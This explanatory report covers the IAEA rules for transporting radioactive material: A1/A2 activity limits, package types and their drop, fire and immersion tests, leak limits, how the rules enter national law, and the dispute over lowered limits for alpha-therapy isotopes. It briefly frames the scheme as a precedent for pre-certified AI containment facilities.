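# Radioactive transport packages, A1 and A2 limits, and the case for a pre-certified containment tier for AI

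## What the transport rules protect against and how they are organized

Radioactive material travels on public roads, railways, ships and aircraft every day, in loads that range from smoke detectors and medical cobalt sources to used reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published safety rules for these journeys since 1961. The current text, the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025), was published in December 2025 as SSR-6 (Rev. 2). It sorts containers into a handful of types with fixed requirements. It also lists two numerical limits, A1 and A2, for each of several hundred radioactive substances, which shippers use to work out which type of container a load needs. This system could be a precedent for artificial intelligence. If an authority can approve a container before its contents are chosen, it might also certify a computing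 facility to hold dangerous AI models before anyone has chosen the models.

Published estimates of the traffic differ. The IAEA gives 20 million shipments a year on the page for its March 2026 *International Conference on the Safe and Secure Transport of Nuclear and Radioactive Material*, and more than 20 million packages elsewhere. *Transport of Radioactive Material*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, gives about 15 million packages, a figure the association repeated in March 2026. According to the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), another industry body, a shipment consists of one or more packages, so 20 million shipments would contain at least 20 million packages. The figures are therefore reliable only to about an order of magnitude. There is less doubt about the make-up of the traffic. The World Nuclear Association estimates that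 about 95% of consignments are unrelated to nuclear power. Of the roughly three million packages that move within the United States each year, only 25 to 100 contain used fuel.

### Activity, dose and the routes into the body

A radionuclide is a kind of atom with an unstable nucleus, such as cobalt-60 or plutonium-239. The nucleus eventually decays and gives off radiation. The activity of a sample is the number of decays per second, measured in becquerels (Bq). One becquerel is a tiny amount, so the limits A1 and A2 are given in terabecquerels (TBq), each a million million becquerels.

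Activity describes the material, but harm depends on the dose a person receives. To calculate the dose, specialists take the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue and weight it for the type of radiation (alpha particles count twenty times as much as gamma rays) and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. The result is in sieverts (Sv). One sievert, received all at once, can cause radiation sickness. Each year, a typical person receives two or three millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) from natural sources. SSR-6 requires a programme of dose assessment for transport workers whose work is likely to add between 1 and 6 mSv in a year, and individual monitoring for anyone likely to receive more than 6 mSv.

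The same activity can give very different doses depending on where the decays happen. Gamma rays and neutrons pass through the wall of a container and can harm a person standing beside it. Shielding, distance and a short stay reduce that external dose. Alpha particles stop in a few centimetres of air or in the outer layer of the skin. An alpha emitter behind a sheet of paper is close to harmless, but if it is inhaled as fine dust, it irradiates lung tissue for as long as it stays there. The standard example is plutonium oxide powder, which the World Nuclear Association describes as harmful to people only if it enters the lungs.

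This difference explains why each radionuclide has two limits. A1 applies to material in special form, which is a solid or a sealed capsule that has passed tests for resistance to breaking, melting and dispersing. A1 depends only on external radiation. A2 applies to the same radionuclide in any other form, such as powder, liquid or gas, and takes account of what people might breathe in, swallow or get on their skin. Both values come from a set of accident scenarios known as the Q system, and they can differ widely. For example, if a shipper knows only that a load contains alpha emitters and has no known neutron emitters, SSR-6 prescribes a default A1 of 0.2 TBq and a default A2 of 0.0003 TBq, more than 600 times lower.

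### Four aims and three levels of severity

The IAEA distinguishes between packaging and a package. The packaging is the receptacle and any other parts it needs to function, such as seals, shielding and shock absorbers. The package is the packaging with its radioactive contents, ready for transport. An empty steel cask is a packaging, and it becomes a package once it has used fuel inside and its lid is bolted down.

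SSR-6 states four things that protection in transport requires (para. 104):

- containment of the radioactive contents;
- control of the external dose rate;
- prevention of criticality;
- prevention of damage caused by heat.

Containment keeps radioactive material away from lungs, skin, soil and water. Dose rate is controlled mostly by shielding, which can be very thick. The casks that carry used fuel to Sweden's central store have steel walls 30 cm thick. Criticality is an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. It can occur only with fissile material, which the IAEA defines by four nuclides (uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241), and only when enough of it comes together in an unfavourable arrangement. Radioactive decay also produces heat, which the package must release without harming the cask, the fuel or anyone nearby. One American cask for used fuel, the HI-STAR 190,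 can handle 38 kilowatts of heat, the output of a dozen or more domestic heaters.

A material can pose one of these hazards strongly and another only weakly. Fresh uranium fuel is so weakly radioactive that it needs no shielding, but it is fissile, and the World Nuclear Association explains that criticality safety depends on the package design and a limit on the number of packages per shipment. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment plants, has low radioactivity but considerable chemical toxicity. A1 and A2 are based on radiation dose, so they don't account for criticality or chemical toxicity, and SSR-6 sets additional requirements for packages that contain either kind of material.

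The IAEA's first means of protection is a graded approach, in which the limits on contents and the performance standards for package designs become stricter as the hazard grows. The second is conditions on the design, operation and maintenance of packages, the third is administrative controls such as approval by a competent authority (the national body that approves designs and enforces the rules), and the last is arrangements for emergencies. Most of the work is therefore done before the journey starts. A slide presentation published by IRPA, the International Radiation Protection Association, explains that this is because the shipper knows the material best and so carries the main responsibility, while the carrier has only a few simple tasks, such as limiting how many packages accumulate in one place and keeping them apart from people and other cargo.

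Performance standards depend on what a package might go through, and SSR-6 distinguishes three levels of severity (para. 106). Routine conditions are those of a journey without incident. Normal conditions include minor mishaps, such as a package falling during loading or standing in the rain. Accident conditions are severe, such as a crash followed by a fire.

The rules do not cover a patient with a radioactive implant, or material that moves only within a regulated site without using public roads or railways. The IAEA expects measures against theft and sabotage during transport, but SSR-6 covers only safety in the narrow sense and does not specify routes or physical protection to prevent them.

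### The package types

| Package type | Typical contents | Conditions the design must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Excepted | Instruments with a little radioactive material inside, very small samples, emptied packagings | Routine |
| Industrial (three subtypes) | Uranium ore concentrate; low-level waste such as clothing, tools and soil; objects with contaminated surfaces | Routine, and for the two stronger subtypes also normal |
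| Type A | Medical and industrial radioisotopes, fresh uranium fuel | Normal |
| Type B(U) | Used fuel, high-level waste set in glass, fresh fuel that contains plutonium | Accident |
| Type B(M) | Similar contents, in designs that depart from some B(U) requirements | Accident |
| Type C | Large quantities carried by air | Accident, with harsher impact and fire than for Type B |

The two kinds of Type B package differ mainly in which countries must approve the design. A B(U) design (U for unilateral) normally needs approval only from the country where it originates. A B(M) design (M for multilateral) needs approval from every country that a shipment starts from, crosses or enters. Industrial packages can be simple because the activity in their contents is spread thinly through a large mass or over a surface, so a person would have to take in an implausible amount of material to receive a serious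 dose.

Type B packages attract most of the public attention but make up a small part of the traffic. The World Nuclear Association reports that they are used in about 750 of France's roughly 300,000 shipments of radioactive material a year. Some are the size of a drum. The largest, for used fuel, weigh up to 110 tonnes empty, hold 6 to 20 tonnes of fuel and cost around $1.6 million each.

Throughout the table, a number expresses how dangerous the contents are, a standard sets out what the container must withstand, and a rule links the two. The number is the load's activity as a multiple of A1 or A2. According to slides by the Organization of Agreement States (2025), an association of American state radiation regulators, A1 and A2 are the ceiling for a Type A package, and the regulations also use them for other purposes because quantities scaled in this way would have equivalent radiological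 consequences. One A2 of a short-lived medical isotope and one A2 of plutonium differ enormously in becquerels, but losing the same fraction of either should lead to about the same dose. An engineer can therefore design a Type A package largely without knowing which radionuclide it will carry.

The separation between contents and container is incomplete, however, and it is weakest at the two ends of the scale. An excepted package faces no drop, fire or immersion test, so the small quantity inside protects people far more than the container does. For a Type B package, the approval covers the contents as well as the container. According to an old article in the IAEA Bulletin, the regulations set no upper limit on the activity in a Type B package, but the approval certificate for each design did. SSR-6 has since added a ceiling for Type B packages that go by air. It still requires the contents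 of every Type B and Type C package to be those specified in the certificate, so having the right number of A2 is not enough to qualify a material for a given Type B cask.

### From an IAEA text to national law

The IAEA cannot legislate, and its safety standards are legally binding only on the agency in its own operations and on states in operations it assists. They gain wider legal force through a process that began with dangerous goods in general. WNTI's *Radioactive Materials Transport* (2006) traces that process to 1953, when the UN's Economic and Social Council asked for a committee to group dangerous goods by type of risk and to propose labels and shipping papers for them. The committee's recommendations, first published in 1956, are known as the Orange Book for the colour of their cover. They divide dangerous goods into nine classes, and radioactive material is Class 7. In 1959 the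 Council said it wanted the newly founded IAEA to draft the recommendations for that class, consistent with the principles the committee had already adopted.

An IAEA requirement still passes through the same UN process today. The UN's sub-committee of experts adds it to the Model Regulations, the current form of the Orange Book, which are only recommendations. The bodies responsible for each mode of transport then write it into their own codes. These include the International Civil Aviation Organization's Technical Instructions for air and the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code for sea. Europe has separate agreements for road (ADR), rail (RID) and inland waterways (ADN). National law then either gives those codes force or sets out its own version. For the United States, *Global DG Compliance Matrix 2026 Update* (2026), a guide from the Institute of Hazardous Materials Management,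 identifies Parts 171 to 180 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations as the binding text and treats model recommendations as planning tools unless that law incorporates or authorizes them. A shipper who relies on IAEA provisions in the United States must also meet American conditions.

Changes to the IAEA's text take years to reach the rules for each mode of transport. The 2025 edition of the European road rules corresponds to the IAEA's 2018 text, according to *Modificaciones de requisitos específicos de la materia radiactiva (Clase 7)* from CSN, Spain's nuclear regulator. The IAEA's 2025 text is planned to reach the road, rail and waterway rules in their 2029 editions, after the UN sub-committee considers the amendments during 2026 for the 25th revised edition of the Model Regulations, according to the *Bulletin of International Carriage by Rail* (2026) from OTIF, the intergovernmental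 organization for rail transport. The sub-committee's last session of the cycle was due to run from 23 November to 1 December 2026, according to Americase's *Executive Summary of the 68th Session of the UN Sub-Committee of Experts* (2026).

American regulators follow their own schedule. On 13 April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up a final rule to harmonize its separate regulation on packaging radioactive material with IAEA standards. The memorandum by Safford (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, shows a docket number from 2016. The commissioners approved the rule, but WNTI's *North American Member News April 2026* (2026) reported that it had not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the official publication for American rules.

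The summary in WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025) lists numerous changes to the A1 and A2 values in the new edition and a ten-year transitional period to implement them. Old and new limits for the same radionuclide are therefore likely to be in use side by side well into the 2030s, and a load allowed in a Type A package under one edition may exceed the limit under the other.

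## How the contents decide the package type

The consignor, the person or organization that prepares a load for transport, chooses the package type from three facts: which radionuclides the load contains, the activity of each, and whether the material is in special form. The main step is to divide the activity by A1 or A2, and the result indicates the package type. The examples here use gigabecquerels (GBq); 1,000 GBq make one terabecquerel.

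Very weak material needs no package type, because the IAEA treats a material as radioactive only if its activity per gram and the total activity in the consignment both exceed exemption values. For caesium-137, a common source in industrial gauges, these values are 10 Bq per gram and 10,000 Bq in total.

### The thresholds

Above the exemption values, one package may hold at most the following:

| Package type | Special form | Other solids | Liquids |
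|---|---|---|---|
| Excepted | 0.001 A1 | 0.001 A2 | 0.0001 A2 |
| Type A | A1 | A2 | A2 |
| Type B, by air | The lower of 3,000 A1 and 100,000 A2 | 3,000 A2 | 3,000 A2 |
| Type B, by land or water | Set by the certificate | Set by the certificate | Set by the certificate |
| Type C | Set by the certificate | Set by the certificate | Set by the certificate |

Liquids have a lower excepted limit because they spill and spread more easily. Instruments have higher limits. Each instrument may contain up to 0.01 A2 of solid material, and a package of them may hold up to 1 A2, provided that inactive parts completely enclose the material. A device that only holds radioactive material doesn't count as an instrument. For packages sent by post, all the excepted limits are ten times lower.

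The air limit for special form has two parts because A1 alone would allow very large quantities of some alpha emitters. Plutonium-239 has an A1 of 40 TBq, so 3,000 A1 would be 120,000 TBq. Its A2 is only 0.001 TBq, so the second part of the rule, which uses A2, lowers the limit to 100 TBq. Loads above the air limits must fly in a Type C package, except for low dispersible material, a solid that has passed tests showing that little of it would spread in an accident. This material may fly in a Type B package in whatever quantity the certificate allows.

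### Caesium-137 at three activities

Caesium-137 has an A1 of 2 TBq and an A2 of 0.5 TBq. Suppose a consignor has 0.4 GBq of it as a loose solid. The excepted package limit for a loose solid is a thousandth of A2, or 0.5 GBq, so the consignor can use an excepted package. If the same 0.4 GBq were dissolved in water, the limit would be 0.05 GBq and the consignor would need a Type A package.

As well as the activity limit, an excepted package must meet a dose rate limit of 5 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) per hour at its surface, but 0.4 GBq of unshielded caesium-137 gives several times that at a distance of one metre. The consignor would have to add a good deal of lead or use a Type A package.

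At 100 GBq, the load is 0.2 A2 if loose and 0.05 A1 if in special form. Both are well above the excepted limits and well below the Type A limits, so a Type A package is enough.

At 2 TBq of caesium-137, the form of the material determines the package type. In a special form capsule, this activity equals the A1 limit, so the IAEA allows it in a Type A package. As a loose powder, it is four times A2 and needs a Type B package, which could go by air because the air limit for loose caesium-137 is 1,500 TBq. The capsule does not reduce the gamma radiation, so both packages need heavy shielding to keep the surface dose rate below the usual maximum of 2 mSv per hour.

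### Dilute material and contaminated objects

For industrial packages, the consignor looks at concentration instead of total activity. Low specific activity (LSA) material has its radioactivity spread through a large mass, and the IAEA divides it into three groups. The first includes uranium ore and unirradiated natural uranium. In the second, solids may contain up to 0.0001 A2 per gram and liquids a tenth of that. The third allows up to 0.002 A2 per gram in solids other than powders, such as waste set in concrete.

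The second group's limit reflects how implausible a serious intake would be. The Q system assumes that a person near an accident breathes in roughly a millionth of a package's contents, which is a millionth of A2 for a Type A package holding one A2. To take in that much from a solid at the LSA limit, a person would have to inhale 10 milligrams of it, which is a great deal of dust. An industrial package can therefore hold many times A2 in total.

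Surface contaminated objects are solid items, such as used pipes and tools, that are not radioactive themselves but have radioactive material on their surfaces. For most beta and gamma emitters, the lower class allows 4 becquerels of removable contamination per square centimetre of accessible surface, and the next class allows 400. The limits for most alpha emitters are ten times lower. An object too large for any package may travel without one, but only with a detailed transport plan and the approval of every country concerned.

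Dilution does not reduce external radiation in the same way, so the IAEA adds a limit of 10 mSv per hour at 3 metres from the unshielded material. The limit protects people if the package loses its shielding in an accident. For caesium-137, the dose-rate limit can be harder to meet than the limit on concentration. Mixing 2 TBq evenly into 40 kg of solid waste would satisfy the second group's limit per gram, but the dose rate at 3 metres would be about twice the maximum unless the waste itself absorbed much of the radiation. WNTI reports that the 2025 edition now allows material above the dose-rate limit to go in a Type B(M) package that does not have to meet all the usual test requirements.

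Limits also apply to each vehicle. A truck or railway wagon may carry a total of no more than 100 A2 of combustible LSA solids in the second and third groups, but non-combustible solids have no such limit.

### Mixtures and unknown contents

Many loads contain several radionuclides. For these, the consignor divides the activity of each one by its own A1 or A2 and adds up the results. A Type A package is allowed if the sum is no more than 1. For example, with 0.2 TBq of loose caesium-137 and 0.2 TBq of loose cobalt-60, whose A2 is 0.4 TBq, the calculation is:

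0.2/0.5 + 0.2/0.4 = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9

The mixture can go in a Type A package. If it contained 0.3 TBq of cobalt, the sum would be 1.15 and the consignor would need a Type B package, even though each nuclide would still be within its own limit.

The calculation is harder when information is missing. If the consignor knows which nuclides are present but not how much there is of each, the IAEA allows them to be grouped, for instance into alpha emitters and beta or gamma emitters. The lowest limit in each group then applies to the whole group. If the nuclides themselves are unknown, the consignor must use default values:

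| What the consignor knows | Default A1 (TBq) | Default A2 (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Only beta or gamma emitters are present | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Alpha emitters are present, but no known neutron emitters | 0.2 | 0.0003 |
| Neutron emitters are present, or there are no relevant data | 0.004 | 0.00008 |

The last A2 is lower than that of any nuclide on the IAEA's list, so missing information can mean that a consignor needs a stronger package. Suppose the 0.4 GBq of solid caesium-137 has lost its label. If the consignor can show only that it emits beta or gamma radiation, it counts as 0.4 A2 and needs a Type A package. With no data at all, it counts as 5 A2 and needs a Type B package. A laboratory measurement that identifies the caesium and rules out other radionuclides would make it eligible for an excepted package again.

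A nuclide that is missing from the list raises a similar problem, even when the consignor knows exactly what it is. The consignor can calculate its A1 and A2, but every country concerned must approve the results. Otherwise, the consignor can use the defaults, which need no approval. During the drafting of the 2025 edition, Switzerland pointed out that an IAEA working group had already calculated and checked values for many unlisted nuclides. A comment table for the IAEA's *Draft Safety Requirements* (2024) shows that an expert meeting recommended a new appendix with more than 1,250 nuclides, but the appendix published in 2025 has only several hundred.

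### Actinium-225 under the old and new limits

Actinium-225 is an alpha emitter used in targeted alpha therapy, in which drug developers attach it to molecules that bind to tumour cells. The 2018 edition set its A2 at 0.006 TBq (6 GBq), so a vial containing 1 GBq held 0.17 A2 and could travel in a Type A package. The 2025 edition lowers the A2 to 0.7 GBq, mainly because new calculations give a much higher skin dose. The same vial now holds 1.4 A2 and needs a Type B package. The A1 of actinium-225 rose from 0.8 to 4 TBq, but this is little help for a drug that travels as a solution.

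Canada and the United States objected to the new A2 values for actinium-225 and five other nuclides of interest for cancer treatment. The old values below are from *Update of the Q system to derive the A1/A2 basic values*, an interim report by the IAEA working group WG A1/A2, and the new ones are from the 2025 edition.

| Nuclide | Old A2 (GBq) | New A2 (GBq) | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
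| Actinium-225 | 6 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Astatine-211 | 500 | 4 | 125 |
| Lead-212 | 200 | 0.9 | 220 |
| Radium-223 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Radium-224 | 20 | 0.8 | 25 |
| Radium-225 | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |

A single patient's dose of actinium-225 is around 10 MBq (0.01 GBq), still far below the Type A limit, but the change affects the larger batches that producers send to drug manufacturers and pharmacies. Because the limit applies to each package, a supplier could divide 1 GBq between two Type A packages. The supplier could also wait about five days for the activity to fall below 0.7 GBq, losing 30% of the product. Neither solution works well for lead-212, because a batch that just fitted into one Type A package under the old limit would now need more than 200, and half of it decays in under 11 hours.

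### The transition period and the response from suppliers

The IAEA allows packages that meet an earlier edition of its transport regulations to use the 2018 activity limits and classification rules until 31 December 2035. The provision refers to the whole section of the 2018 edition that contains them, so it does not appear to let a consignor use the 2018 limit for one nuclide and the newer limit for another in the same package.

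National rules may also keep the old limits for some time. A copy of the American regulations in CustomsMobile's *Table of A1 and A2 values for radionuclides*, last checked in February 2026, still gives actinium-225 an A2 of 0.006 TBq. Under those rules, the 1 GBq vial can go in a Type A package. Giantelli (2025), in *Introduction to the International Atomic Energy Agency's "Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material"*, said the two responsible American agencies would assess the new edition for possible changes to their rules.

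Opposition to the new values was slow to appear. Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, received no submissions in a public consultation in September and October 2023, according to its *Updated A1 and A2 values for the revised IAEA Regulations* (2023). Australia and Canada later raised the possible effect on alpha therapies during the IAEA's review. In 2024 Canada cited a position paper by CORAR, an industry group for radionuclides and radiopharmaceuticals, and asked the IAEA to restore the old A2 values for the six nuclides. It argued that the lower limits would make the isotopes harder to transport and that the skin-dose model behind them was too conservative.

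The United States accepted the new calculations as valid but also wanted to keep the six old values. It argued that if those values were acceptable during a ten-year transition, the IAEA could use the time to study them further without reducing safety. It also warned that countries might otherwise make their own exceptions. The IAEA rejected both requests because it saw no scientific justification for excluding particular nuclides and expected the transition period to give the industry enough time to adapt.

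The IAEA's case for replacing the old limits is stronger for some of these nuclides than for others. Giantelli names ten whose old values underestimated doses by more than a factor of ten. They include astatine-211, lead-212, radium-224 and radium-225, but not actinium-225 or radium-223. Keeping the old limits for the first four would leave a much larger gap between the limit and the dose it is supposed to represent than keeping them for the other two.

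There is also little evidence so far about the cost to patients. The United States acknowledged that the effectiveness of alpha treatments and the cost of the new limits were uncertain. Brown (2026), in *3rd International Workshop on Medical Radioisotopes Supply*, reports that the two newer therapies already approved both use lutetium-177. The A2 for this beta emitter rose slightly, from 0.7 to 0.8 TBq. But around 250 clinical trials are testing various isotopes, and the industry expects therapeutic isotopes to grow by about 30% a year over the next five to ten years.

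Suppliers are still trying to change the limits. At the April 2026 workshop in Paris, the industry association Nuclear Medicine Europe named the A2 values for alpha therapy as one of its main transport concerns. CORAR wanted to work with WNTI through the IAEA's task group on A1 and A2. Brown also suggested asking the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, which hosted the workshop, for data on how the change would affect cancer treatment.

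## What each package type must survive

An excepted package doesn't have to pass any tests and must only follow the IAEA's general design rules. For example, people must be able to lift it and secure it to a vehicle, vibration must not loosen its nuts and bolts, and its materials must not react with each other or with the contents. If it goes by air, it must also stay closed at temperatures from −40°C to +55°C and at the low outside pressure found at high altitude. Every other package type must follow the same general rules and meet further requirements.

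The weakest industrial package adds only a minimum size of 10 cm in every direction. The middle subtype must also pass a drop test and a stacking test, and the strongest must pass the four basic tests for a Type A package. According to the IAEA's 2022 advisory material for the 2018 edition, the minimum size exists because a smaller package could slip into someone's pocket and because the standard warning labels are 10 cm square. The advisory material also explains many of the tests. The IAEA is still revising it to match the 2025 edition, according to WNTI's *Call for volunteers for IAEA consultancy meeting for TECDOC*.

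### Type A: rain, rough handling and stacking

The basic tests for a Type A package are:

1. **Water spray.** The package stands in simulated rain of about 5 cm per hour for at least an hour.
2. **Free drop.** A package under 5 tonnes falls 1.2 m onto a hard, flat target. The height decreases in steps to 0.3 m for packages of 15 tonnes or more.
3. **Stacking.** For 24 hours, the package carries five times its own maximum weight or about 1.3 tonnes per square metre, whichever is greater.
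4. **Penetration.** A 6 kg bar, 3.2 cm thick with a rounded end, falls 1 m onto the weakest part of the package.

The water spray comes before each of the other tests. A laboratory can put one package through all of them or use three packages, as long as it soaks each one first. If the water comes from four sides at once, the testers normally wait two hours for it to soak in. The spray matters most for cardboard and water-soluble glue. A designer can usually show by argument alone that a metal drum would pass.

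The drop represents a fall from a vehicle or from someone's hands. Heavy packages fall a shorter distance because handlers are less likely to drop them from a height. Light cardboard and wooden boxes also have to survive a 0.3 m drop onto each corner. The bar represents an object such as a metal tube or a bicycle handlebar.

Packages for liquids and most gases must pass two more tests, a 9 m drop and a 1.7 m fall of the bar. If the designer can show that one test is more severe for a particular package, only that test is required. Packages for tritium gas and noble gases, such as krypton and xenon, are exempt from both. The IAEA is stricter here because liquids leak more easily than solids, and a gas container that fails would release all its contents. A package for liquids must also have either enough absorbent material to soak up twice the volume of the liquid or a second container around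 the first.

To pass, a Type A package must not lose or disperse any of its contents, and the highest dose rate at its surface must not rise by more than 20%. The IAEA has never set a numerical leak limit for Type A packages. In its guidance, it suggests filling the package with a harmless substitute, placing it in a vacuum and looking for anything that has escaped, or weighing it before and after. For gases, a simple bubble test may be enough. These methods are crude compared with those for Type B, but a Type A package can hold no more than A1 or A2, which limits the harm from an undetected leak.

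### Type B and Type C: crash, fire and deep water

Type B and Type C packages must withstand the four basic Type A tests and the accident tests below.

| Test | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|
| Drop onto a flat target | 9 m, unless the crush test applies | 9 m |
| Crush by a 500 kg steel plate falling 9 m | Only for certain light packages | All packages |
| Puncture | 1 m drop onto a flat-ended steel bar 15 cm thick | 3 m drop onto a pointed steel probe; for packages under 250 kg, the probe falls instead |
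| Fire averaging at least 800°C | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| High-speed impact | None | 90 metres per second |
| Immersion | 15 m for 8 hours, and 200 m for 1 hour if the contents exceed 100,000 A2 | 200 m for 1 hour |

A package that falls 9 m lands at about 48 km/h. The Type C high-speed impact test is at 324 km/h, with about 46 times as much energy. A laboratory can use a separate specimen for this test, but a single specimen must go through the Type C drop, crush, puncture and fire tests in that order.

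A light package hits the ground with little energy in the drop test, but in a real accident something heavy could land on it. The crush test covers that case. For Type B, it replaces the 9 m drop if the package weighs no more than 500 kg, is no denser than water and holds more than 1,000 A2 of material that is not in special form. Packages for plutonium powder are often light enough to qualify because alpha emitters need little shielding.

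In the fire test, flames must surround the whole package. The assessment assumes that the package has warmed up on a sunny day at 38°C and that its contents are producing as much heat as the design allows. Afterwards, nobody may cool the package or put out any part still burning. Measurements continue until the temperatures inside are falling, because heat can keep moving inwards after the flames die.

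The immersion test for Type B can use a fresh specimen, since a crash, a long fire and deep water are very unlikely to occur together. The 200 m test is meant to show that a package lost at sea would keep its solid contents inside until a salvage crew could recover it. That is roughly the depth of the continental shelf, where studies found that a lost package of used fuel could expose people to radiation through seafood. The containment system must not rupture, but there is no numerical leak limit.

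Uranium hexafluoride is chemically hazardous, so its cylinders have their own tests. Cylinders holding 0.1 kg or more must normally withstand a hydraulic pressure test, the Type A free drop and the 30-minute fire. Those holding 9 tonnes or more can be exempted from the fire requirement if all the countries concerned agree.

### The target, the angle and the order

The flat target for the drop tests must be so rigid that making it more rigid would not significantly increase the damage to the package. One suitable design is a steel plate 4 cm thick on a concrete block, with a combined mass at least ten times that of the package. For the Type C impact, the target should have 100 times the package's mass. Almost all the impact energy then deforms the package. Soil or a vehicle would give way and absorb some of that energy, so a real crash would usually have to be faster to cause the same damage.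 A rigid target also makes tests easier to repeat in another country, since soil varies from place to place.

The package must hit the target at the angle that causes the most damage, which is not always obvious. A long, thin package that lands on one end can be damaged more when the other end slaps down a moment later. In the puncture test, some designs are most vulnerable at a tilt of 20 to 30 degrees, because the edge of the bar starts to cut into the outer shell. The worst angle for a lid seal may also differ from the worst for the shielding, so designers may need several specimens, or calculations that rule out the less damaging angles.

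Type B packages must also survive cumulative damage. The same specimen goes through the mechanical tests and then the fire, and the drops must be ordered to leave it as vulnerable to heat as possible. For example, if a drop tears the steel casing around lead shielding, the fire can melt the lead and let it run out. Testing one package in the drop and another in the fire could miss this failure. Even in an undamaged casing, the lead expands as it heats and may burst the steel.

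A package can pass even if it is too badly damaged to use again. It only has to retain enough of its contents and shielding and, if it carries fissile material, still prevent a chain reaction.

### Tests on the material itself

Special form material has to pass tests without any packaging:

- a 9 m drop onto the rigid target;
- a blow from a steel bar, equivalent to a 1.4 kg weight falling 1 m;
- a similar blow to one end of the specimen while a clamp holds the other, for long, thin sources only;
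- ten minutes at 800°C.

A laboratory can use a new specimen for each test. After each test, it checks the specimen for leaks, for example by soaking it in warm water, leaving it in humid air for a week and soaking it again. No more than 2,000 Bq may escape into the water, which is a billionth of the contents of a capsule holding 2 TBq of caesium-137.

The heat test for special form is a third as long as the fire test for a Type B package. WG A1/A2 noted that some material could therefore escape from a capsule in a severe accident. Partly for this reason, it gave 21 radionuclides an A1 of 40 TBq, even though their external radiation alone would not have required a limit.

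Low dispersible material may be flown in a Type B package in larger quantities than usual, but it must withstand the 90 metres per second impact and the 60-minute fire without its packaging. A separate specimen may be used for each test. Neither test may release more than 100 A2 into the air as gas or fine particles. After each test, the material is immersed in water for a week, and no more than 100 A2 may leach into the water.

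### Four ways to prove that a design passes

The IAEA accepts four kinds of evidence, alone or in combination:

- tests on prototypes or samples of the packaging;
- earlier successful tests on a sufficiently similar design;
- tests on scale models;
- calculation or reasoned argument, if the method is reliable or errs on the side of caution.

Scale models are useful for packages that are too large and expensive to destroy. A quarter-scale model of a 100-tonne cask weighs about 1.6 tonnes. Engineers build it from the same materials and drop it from the full 9 m, so it lands at the same speed as the real cask. The stresses and strains are then the same as in the real cask, but the forces are one-sixteenth as large and the model decelerates four times as fast. The IAEA's guidance recommends models of at least quarter scale, and generally full-size specimens for packages of up to a tonne.

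Seals and fires are harder to scale. A leak past a small seal is a poor predictor of a leak past a large one, so engineers measure how far the scale model's bolts have stretched and its sealing surfaces have moved. They scale up these measurements and test a full-size seal with the same loss of compression. To assess the effects of fire, they can burn a pool of kerosene-like fuel beneath a full-size package, heat the package in a furnace, or calculate how the heat would spread. Even a real fire test usually requires some calculation, because its starting conditions rarely match the required ones exactly.

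A simple formula in the guidance shows how calculation can help at an early stage. It estimates how thick the outer steel shell of a lead-shielded package must be to resist the puncture bar:

t = 2148.5 × (w/s)^0.7

Here t is the thickness in centimetres, w is the mass of the package in kilograms and s is the tensile strength of the steel in pascals. For a 10-tonne package and steel with a strength of 400 million pascals, t is about 1.3 cm. The formula comes from tests on mild steel backed by lead. The guidance recommends it only for preliminary design, and it may underestimate the thickness needed for narrow packages or angled impacts.

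An authority can therefore approve a Type B design even if nobody has dropped or burned a full-size example. The quality of the evidence then depends on how well engineers have checked their models and computer codes against real tests. Calculation can also cover many more angles of impact than tests on a single prototype.

### How much a Type B package may leak

For Type B and Type C packages, the IAEA sets numerical limits on leaks. After the basic tests, a package may lose no more than a millionth of A2 per hour. After the accident tests, it may lose no more than A2 in total over a week, except for krypton-85, which has a separate limit. The package must also keep enough shielding to hold the dose rate 1 metre away to 10 mSv per hour or less. It cannot rely on filters or mechanical cooling to stay within the release limits.

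The limits look very different in becquerels:

| Release limit | Caesium-137 (A2 = 0.5 TBq) | Americium-241 (A2 = 0.002 TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour after the basic tests | 0.5 MBq (500,000 Bq) | 2 kBq (2,000 Bq) |
| Total in the week after the accident tests | 0.5 TBq | 0.002 TBq |

Americium-241 is an alpha emitter and much more dangerous to inhale than caesium, so its activity limits are 250 times lower. By mass, the hourly limits are about 0.16 micrograms of caesium and 0.016 micrograms of americium.

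The IAEA's principle is that a Type B package should not release any radioactive material. But nobody can guarantee perfect containment, so engineers need a figure to test against. The hourly limit is based on a worker who travels in an enclosed vehicle with a leaking package. The weekly limit allows about 6,000 times as much release as a week at the hourly limit. For the weekly limit, the IAEA assumes that after a severe accident, everyone nearby would either leave quickly or work under the supervision of radiation specialists. Under those conditions, it considers anyone unlikely to receive more than a worker's annual dose limit.

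A Type B package may hold thousands of A2, but after the accident tests it may release no more in a week than a Type A package may hold as loose material.

If several radionuclides could leak, the designer adds up each one's fraction of its release limit, as for a mixed load. The calculation leaves out material that couldn't escape, such as solid pieces too large to fit through a gap in a seal.

### From becquerels to a leak test

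Directly measuring a release of 2,000 Bq per hour would be impractical for most packages, especially if the laboratory had to repeat the test for each radionuclide. Engineers instead calculate how large a leak the limit allows, then use a harmless gas to test for leaks of that size.

For a liquid or gas that contains one radionuclide, the largest permitted leak, L, in cubic metres per second, is:

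- after the basic tests: L = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ × A2/C
- after the accident tests: L = 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ × A2/C

C is the concentration of the radionuclide in TBq per cubic metre, and A2 is in TBq. The first constant is a millionth divided by the number of seconds in an hour, and the second is 1 divided by the number of seconds in a week. The second formula gives an average leak rate because only the total for the week matters, so a package could leak quickly at first and then stop.

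Suppose a Type B package holds 10 litres of solution containing 10 TBq of caesium-137, a concentration of 1,000 TBq per cubic metre. After the basic tests, the maximum permitted leak rate, L, is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ cubic metres per second, or half a cubic millimetre of liquid per hour. After the accident tests, the package may lose up to half a litre in a week. If it held the same activity of americium-241 instead, the limits would be 0.002 cubic millimetres per hour and 2 millilitres in a week.

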